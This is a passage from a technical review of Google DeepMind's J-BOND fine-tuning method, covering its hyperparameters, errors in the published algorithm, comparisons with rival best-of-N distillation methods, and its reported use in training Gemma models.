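The anchor's master copy should be in 32-bit precision, because rounding in a 16-bit format can erase the anchor updates without raising an error, as if η were zero. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a weight drifts at most about 0.00015 from its anchor over 50 steps, and an anchor update with η = 0.02 covers 2% of that gap, or 0.000003. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding would erase the update every time.

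**γ sets the strength of the extra KL penalty.** Google DeepMind tested γ = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 on Gemma 2B with η = 0.05. Larger values slowed the policy's movement away from the reference and improved the reward/KL trade-off. Movement slows because, with an ideal reward, the backward KL term and the extra penalty together pull the policy toward the anchor's distribution multiplied by p^(β/(β+γ)). At β = 0.5, this is best-of-2 for γ = 0, but only "best-of-1.5" for γ = 0.5 and "best-of-1.2" for γ = 2.

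This penalty ties the policy to the moving anchor, not to the reference policy, so it slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that repeated best-of-n can converge to a policy that a KL penalty holds near the reference, if each round mixes some of the reference policy back in. J-BOND doesn't do this mixing, so the developer must choose when to stop training, even with a large γ.

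A very high γ can also make training unstable. Zhang and Ba analysed the gap between a policy and its moving anchor under plain gradient steps. Translated into J-BOND's notation, the gap stays bounded only if

learning rate × (β + γ) × λ < 2 − η

where λ measures how sharply the policy's output responds to its most sensitive combination of weights. The right-hand side is 1.98 at η = 0.02 and 1.90 at η = 0.1, so the anchor's speed hardly matters here, while the learning rate and γ matter directly. J-BOND uses Adam and also has a fine-tuning term, so the formula indicates which settings to reduce but not a safe value.

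The warning signs below follow from the update rule, not from failed runs that anyone has reported.

| Setting | Values tried | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0 to 1 | Bad answers persist and reward rises slowly | Answers to the same prompt become nearly identical |
| η | 0.01 to 0.1 | Reward flattens with the worst-of-three share near one sixth | KL from the reference climbs quickly and reward becomes erratic |
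| γ | 0 to 2 | KL from the reference rises steeply for each gain in reward | Reward and KL barely move, or the gap to the anchor oscillates |

These ablations all measured success by a reward model's scores on chat prompts. For long reasoning or tool use, the form of the KL term may itself be a problem. J-BOND's log-ratio covers the whole answer, so each token is also penalised for divergence at all later tokens. In Zhang and Ba's search task, WARP, an earlier method with a moving anchor and this kind of penalty, reached only 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for the ordinary baseline. WARP differs in other ways too, such as training several policies, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Penalising each token separately would avoid the problem, but the policy would then no longer be training towards the best-of-2 distribution.

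### Errors in the printed algorithm

The most serious error is in the sign of the extra KL term. The paper's Equation 19 adds γ · KL(π ‖ π_anchor) to the quantity that training minimises. The gradient of this term is the average of γ · ℓ · ∇ ln π(y), consistent with the general formula in Shah and colleagues, so a descent step has to subtract it. Algorithm 2 in the ICLR version puts the term inside a bracket with a minus sign in front, so a descent step adds it instead. The 2024 version places the minus signs differently, but the result is the same. Reversing the sign in front of the bracket would not fix this, because it would also reverse the forward and backward parts.

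As written, the algorithm penalises the log-ratio with weight β − γ instead of β + γ. At β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the two terms cancel and no penalty keeps the policy near its anchor. With the same β and γ = 1 or 2, the update rewards the policy for moving away. In the published ablation, a larger γ kept the policy closer to the reference, so Google DeepMind's code presumably had the correct sign. A new implementation can be tested with two short runs, at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The γ = 1 run should stay closer to the anchor.

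Several smaller slips can also mislead a programmer:

- **The comparison in the reward.** The definition in the main text penalises y if it scores strictly below both anchor answers, but the appendix opens with "no higher than". The strict version is correct, because the derivation uses the probability that both anchor answers are strictly better. The difference matters when scores tie. If a checker marks answers as right or wrong, the appendix's version would penalise a correct answer whenever both anchor answers were also correct.
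- **The policy in Equation 19.** The extra KL term contains π_t, the current policy, where it should contain π, the policy that the minimisation varies. Taken literally, the term is a constant and has no effect.
- **The missing logarithm.** This slip, in Section 4.2's practical BOND reward, doesn't affect J-BOND's two-valued reward. It matters again if a developer draws more anchor samples and estimates the quantile directly. With a best-of-2 target, the backward part would then favour the best answer over the worst by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, relative to the anchor.

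### Public implementations

There seems to be no public reference code to check these points against. Hugging Face's *TRL*, a widely used open-source library for fine-tuning language models, lists neither BOND nor J-BOND among its trainers. It does include RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. RLOO is a reasonable starting point, but a developer would have to add generation from the anchor, the two-valued reward, the fine-tuning term and the moving average.

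Yang, Mei and colleagues built what they call a variant of J-BOND on top of code for a different method, and used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations of 20,000 prompts. Between the first and third iterations, the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of ten, fell from 7.86 to 7.78. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 77.7% to 77.4%, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. The changes are small, and the paper doesn't specify the variant's reward, anchor updates or KL sign. They could reflect a weakness of J-BOND, a difference in the variant, or the printed sign error.

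## Judging the result: baselines, rival methods and use in Gemma

To judge whether J-BOND trains a better policy than other methods, Sessa and colleagues rely mainly on a plot of reward against KL divergence, supported by a table of benchmark scores.

### Reading a reward/KL plot

The horizontal axis of a reward/KL plot is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, and the vertical axis is its average reward. Every run starts at zero divergence with the reference policy's average reward, and moves right as training changes the policy. Readers can compare two methods by checking which curve is higher at the same divergence. Comparing only final rewards can mislead, because longer training or a weaker KL penalty can raise the reward. The comparison is valid only if both runs used the same reference policy, reward model and prompts.

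No curve on this plot can rise above the standard RLHF optimum, so a method can beat REINFORCE here only if REINFORCE was imperfectly optimised. Beating it therefore doesn't mean the method has a better objective. The plot can't show reward hacking either, because its vertical axis is the same score that training pushes up.

### J-BOND against REINFORCE on Gemma 7B

Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with J-BOND, using an anchor speed of η = 0.02, and with REINFORCE, using regularisation strengths β_RL of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. REINFORCE sampled two answers per prompt and used the reward of each as the baseline for the other.

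REINFORCE was sensitive to the regularisation strength β_RL, and stronger regularisation lowered both the divergence and the reward. J-BOND's reward kept rising while its divergence grew roughly linearly, and its curve lay above all four REINFORCE curves.

Unlike REINFORCE, J-BOND rewards rank, fine-tunes on winning answers and follows a moving anchor. The experiments lack a control that gives REINFORCE a moving anchor, though Sessa and colleagues cite earlier alignment methods that benefit from one. J-BOND also drew three answers per prompt to REINFORCE's two, so each step needed 50% more generation. A third answer for REINFORCE would have halved the variance of its baseline. The Gemma experiments also leave out best-of-N sampling itself, so they don't show how closely J-BOND matches the method it is meant to copy.

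J-BOND has the practical advantage of not requiring β_RL to be chosen in advance. Training REINFORCE at all four values of β_RL takes eight answers per prompt at each step, compared with three for a single J-BOND run. But someone still has to decide when to stop J-BOND, and a reward that keeps rising doesn't help with that decision. A sensible procedure is to save checkpoints at regular intervals of divergence and compare them on something that training did not optimise, such as human preferences or tasks with checkable answers.

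Sessa and colleagues did evaluate several checkpoints on four benchmarks, without giving worked examples in the prompt. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, MATH of competition problems, and BBH of varied reasoning tasks. Their scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Standard RLHF | J-BOND | Difference | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
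| GPQA | 26.6 | 31.2 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 54.2 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| MATH | 26.8 | 28 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| BBH | 53.3 | 54.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The paper gives no error bars, so the last column is calculated from the usual number of test questions (448 for GPQA's main set, 1,319 for GSM8K, 5,000 for MATH and 6,511 for BBH), assuming the two policies' mistakes are independent. On that basis, only the GSM8K difference is clearly larger than chance would explain. GPQA offers four options per question, so 26.6% is barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

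Even the GSM8K result is ambiguous, because the table omits the reference policy's score. J-BOND may have improved the model's mathematics, or REINFORCE may have damaged it. The second is plausible because the training prompts were conversational, and a policy that drifts far from its reference can forget earlier skills. The reported scores come from the best checkpoints, but Sessa and colleagues don't explain how they chose them, how many they tried for each method, or whether one checkpoint produced a whole row of results. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, and the method with more checkpoints benefits more.

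For the side-by-side test, Google's Gemini model compared each policy's answers on held-out prompts with those of three models from the French company Mistral. Scores ran from −1.5 ("much worse") to 1.5 ("much better"):

| Opponent | Standard RLHF | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |

These differences are tiny. The verdicts move in steps of 0.5, so a gain of 0.02 is equivalent to one verdict in 25 moving up one step. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 and were independent, even the largest gap, 0.03, would need more than 5,000 prompts to reach two standard errors. Using the same prompts for both policies would lower that number, but the paper doesn't state how many prompts were used. Sessa and colleagues write that J-BOND "consistently and significantly outperforms" REINFORCE. "Consistently"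 is accurate for all seven comparisons, but only the GSM8K result gives good support for "significantly".

### Other ways to copy best-of-N

Several groups have tried to train the benefits of best-of-N sampling into a model. Their methods differ in the objective and in how much text they have to generate:

| Method | What it optimises | Answers generated per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on winners | Forward KL | N from the model being sampled |
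| vBoN | Backward KL, fixed N | About 200 from the reference, once, plus the policy's own during training |
| BoNBoN | Contrast between best and worst, plus fine-tuning on the best | N from the reference, once |
| J-BOND | Both KLs, against a moving anchor | 3 at every step |
| WIND | Win rate against the current policy, with a KL penalty | 2 in every iteration |

**Fine-tuning on winners** is the simplest rival method. *RAFT* (2023) describes a version that trains on the best of K answers in each of several rounds. Generation and training happen separately, so the method needs less GPU memory than ordinary reinforcement learning, and developers can check the selected answers for signs of reward hacking before training on them. Meta also fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-N answers. However, the policy never learns from its own bad answers, a weakness that Sessa and colleagues also found with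 pure forward KL. Amini and colleagues tried a single round of this fine-tuning on film reviews and could not get a good balance of reward and divergence.

**vBoN** (variational best-of-N), Amini and colleagues' own method, is the closest to BOND. It minimises only the backward KL, for an N fixed in advance. It uses PPO, a more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithm than REINFORCE. Before training, it samples the reference policy many times for each prompt and stores the estimated quantiles. Training then takes as long as an ordinary PPO run, and the developer can reuse the stored estimates for any N.

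In their first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, varying the regularisation of each method. They then identified the trained models on the Pareto front, meaning those for which no other model had a better combination of reward and divergence. vBoN produced 50% of these models, PPO on the raw score 33%, DPO (which trains directly on pairs of answers) 10% and BoNBoN 7%. When they used win rate instead of reward, vBoN's share was again 50%, but DPO's rose to 42% and PPO's fell to 4%. The ranking of vBoN's rivals therefore depends heavily on the measure.

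The second experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model for evaluation than for training. vBoN clearly beat PPO when sampling at low temperatures, which favour the most likely words, and roughly matched it at higher ones. Each method ran at only one regularisation strength, so part of vBoN's lead could come from optimising more strongly for reward. In both experiments, distillation recovered much of the benefit of best-of-N sampling, which still did better than every trained model.

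Sessa and colleagues object that vBoN's preparation is impractical with millions of prompts. Answer counts support this objection, since a million prompts need 200 million answers at 200 each, while one pass of J-BOND needs 3 million. Amini and colleagues found that 32 answers per prompt already gave competitive results, which would reduce vBoN's requirement to about ten times that of J-BOND.

For their comparison on Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues therefore built a variant of vBoN that needs less compute, replacing the stored quantiles with J-BOND's two-valued reward (−2.77 or 0). They ran it at N = 4, 8, 64, 128 and 512, and J-BOND had the better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

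This comparison is weak evidence that J-BOND beats vBoN with accurate quantiles. It is stronger evidence that a two-sample reward needs a moving anchor, because this crude reward works badly with a fixed reference when N is large. The variant's optimum multiplies the reference probability of an answer at quantile p by a factor proportional to exp(−2.77(N − 1)(1 − p)²). The resulting average quantile almost exactly matches that of best-of-4 at N = 4, but only that of about best-of-66 at N = 512. At the N = 512 optimum, roughly one answer in 2,800 would receive a penalty, so a batch of 128 answers would usually contain none. J-BOND avoids this problem because its anchor improves along with the policy, and a sixth to a third of the policy's answers continue to receive the penalty.

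**BoNBoN**, which Gui and colleagues published in 2024, uses both the best and the worst of N reference answers. One part of its loss is fine-tuning on the best answer. The other pushes the policy to prefer the best answer over the worst by the margin that the best-of-N distribution implies. Measured as a difference in ln(π/π_ref), that margin averages

(N − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

or 5.5 at N = 4 and 18.1 at N = 8. (Amini and colleagues print the reciprocal, which would be far too small.) BoNBoN can work entirely from stored answers and needs no quantile estimates, but a larger N requires more samples. In Amini and colleagues' summarisation test it was competitive only at low temperatures. That test comes from the developers of a rival method, although they did follow Gui and colleagues' advice on balancing the two parts of the loss.

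### WIND and the cost of iterative BOND

In *Faster WIND*, Yang and colleagues call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive" because every round needs several samples per prompt. Their alternative, WIND (win rate dominance), is based on a link between repeated best-of-n and self-play, in which a model trains against itself.

Yang and colleagues proved that exact repeated best-of-n converges to an equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player chooses a policy. At equilibrium, neither player gains by changing policy. A player's payoff is the average logarithm of the probability that its answer scores at least as high as a random answer from the opponent, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the opponent is the anchor, this logarithm is exactly the log reward quantile in BOND.

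WIND replaces the log probability with the win rate, which is easier to estimate. With no KL penalty, the equilibrium that repeated best-of-n reaches also solves WIND's game, and with a small penalty the two solutions are very close. Before training reaches that point, however, WIND puts less pressure than BOND on the very worst answers, because moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd no longer counts more than moving it from the 98th to the 99th.

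In practice, WIND samples two answers per prompt from the current policy, compares them and adjusts the policy by regression. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against SPPO, another self-play method, and their own variant of J-BOND. After three iterations the scores were:

| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-BOND variant | 76.12 | 77.36 | 65.83 | 7.78 |
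| SPPO | 74.91 | 80.86 | 65.60 | 7.91 |
| WIND | 77.18 | 79.31 | 65.87 | 8.20 |

WIND beat the J-BOND variant on all four tests, but by only 14 problems on GSM8K and by a negligible margin on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The clearest gap is on MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations. All three methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a sixth of the rate Sessa and colleagues used for J-BOND, so the variant may have been poorly tuned.

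Yang and colleagues also report that WIND took less time, mainly because it generated data faster. The criticism that BOND needs prohibitive amounts of computation applies much more to BOND with many samples per round than to J-BOND, which needs three answers per prompt where WIND needs two.

This appears to be the only published test of BOND by people outside the original team. It is only partly independent, because four of its eight authors worked at Google DeepMind.

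A more recent study supports the moving target, though not BOND as a whole. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Best-of-N*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend products. Their baseline was distillation in the style of vBoN, with quantiles from a fixed set of 128 reference answers. Once the policy beat all of these, every further improvement received the same reward, and training stalled. Their method, BLADE, adds the policy's current answers to the comparison set:

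estimated quantile = (R + τ · C) / (128 + τ · 16)

where R and C are the numbers of reference and current answers that score lower, 16 is the number of current answers, and τ sets their weight. On Amazon music data, a standard measure of ranking quality rose from 0.0333 with the fixed set to 0.0410. Gains on the other two datasets were about 3% and 5%. Setting τ too high made the results worse, because 16 answers give a noisy estimate. J-BOND's anchor addresses the same problem differently, by replacing the old comparison answers altogether.

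### From Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 4

In the 2024 version of their paper, Sessa and colleagues state that Google used J-BOND to train released models. They list Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B), which replaces the usual transformer design, and CodeGemma 1.1, which writes computer code. They introduce the list with "such as", so Gemma 2's absence doesn't show that Google trained it without J-BOND. The ICLR version of the paper omits the statement.

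Sessa and colleagues cite Gemma 1.1 7B's wins over Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety and instruction following as evidence of "competitive performance". The two companies' models differ in their data, architecture and every stage of training, so the comparison shows that J-BOND could be part of a competitive model, but not how much it contributed.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP. WARM averages the weights of several reward models into a single, more reliable one. WARP trains several policies and averages their weights. The report doesn't explain the improvements, so the J-BOND algorithm published in 2024 does not fully describe how Google trained Gemma 3.

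Google DeepMind also changed the rewards. Besides reward models trained on human feedback, it used the results of running code and the known answers to mathematics problems. Such checks often give several answers the same score. J-BOND's published reward penalizes a wrong answer to a mathematics problem only if both anchor answers are right. If the anchor solves a problem 10% of the time, only 1% of wrong answers are penalized, so the backward part would learn very little from hard problems. Google DeepMind has not said publicly whether the improved version deals with this.

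Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0% on MATH, against 55.6% for Gemma 2 27B, and its preliminary rating in Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, was 1338 against 1220. Google DeepMind credits the new post-training recipe with much of the improvement. Besides BOND, that recipe included distillation from a large teacher model, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's outputs, as well as new rewards and filtered data. The ablations cover architecture, vision and the size of the teacher in pre-training, but none removes BOND or replaces it with another algorithm, so BOND's share of the gain is unknown.

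Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3", plus a thinking mode that lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Its description of post-training doesn't name BOND. Gemma 4 may still use a modified form of BOND, but the wording would also fit a recipe that kept the teacher and the rewards and changed the reinforcement learning algorithm.
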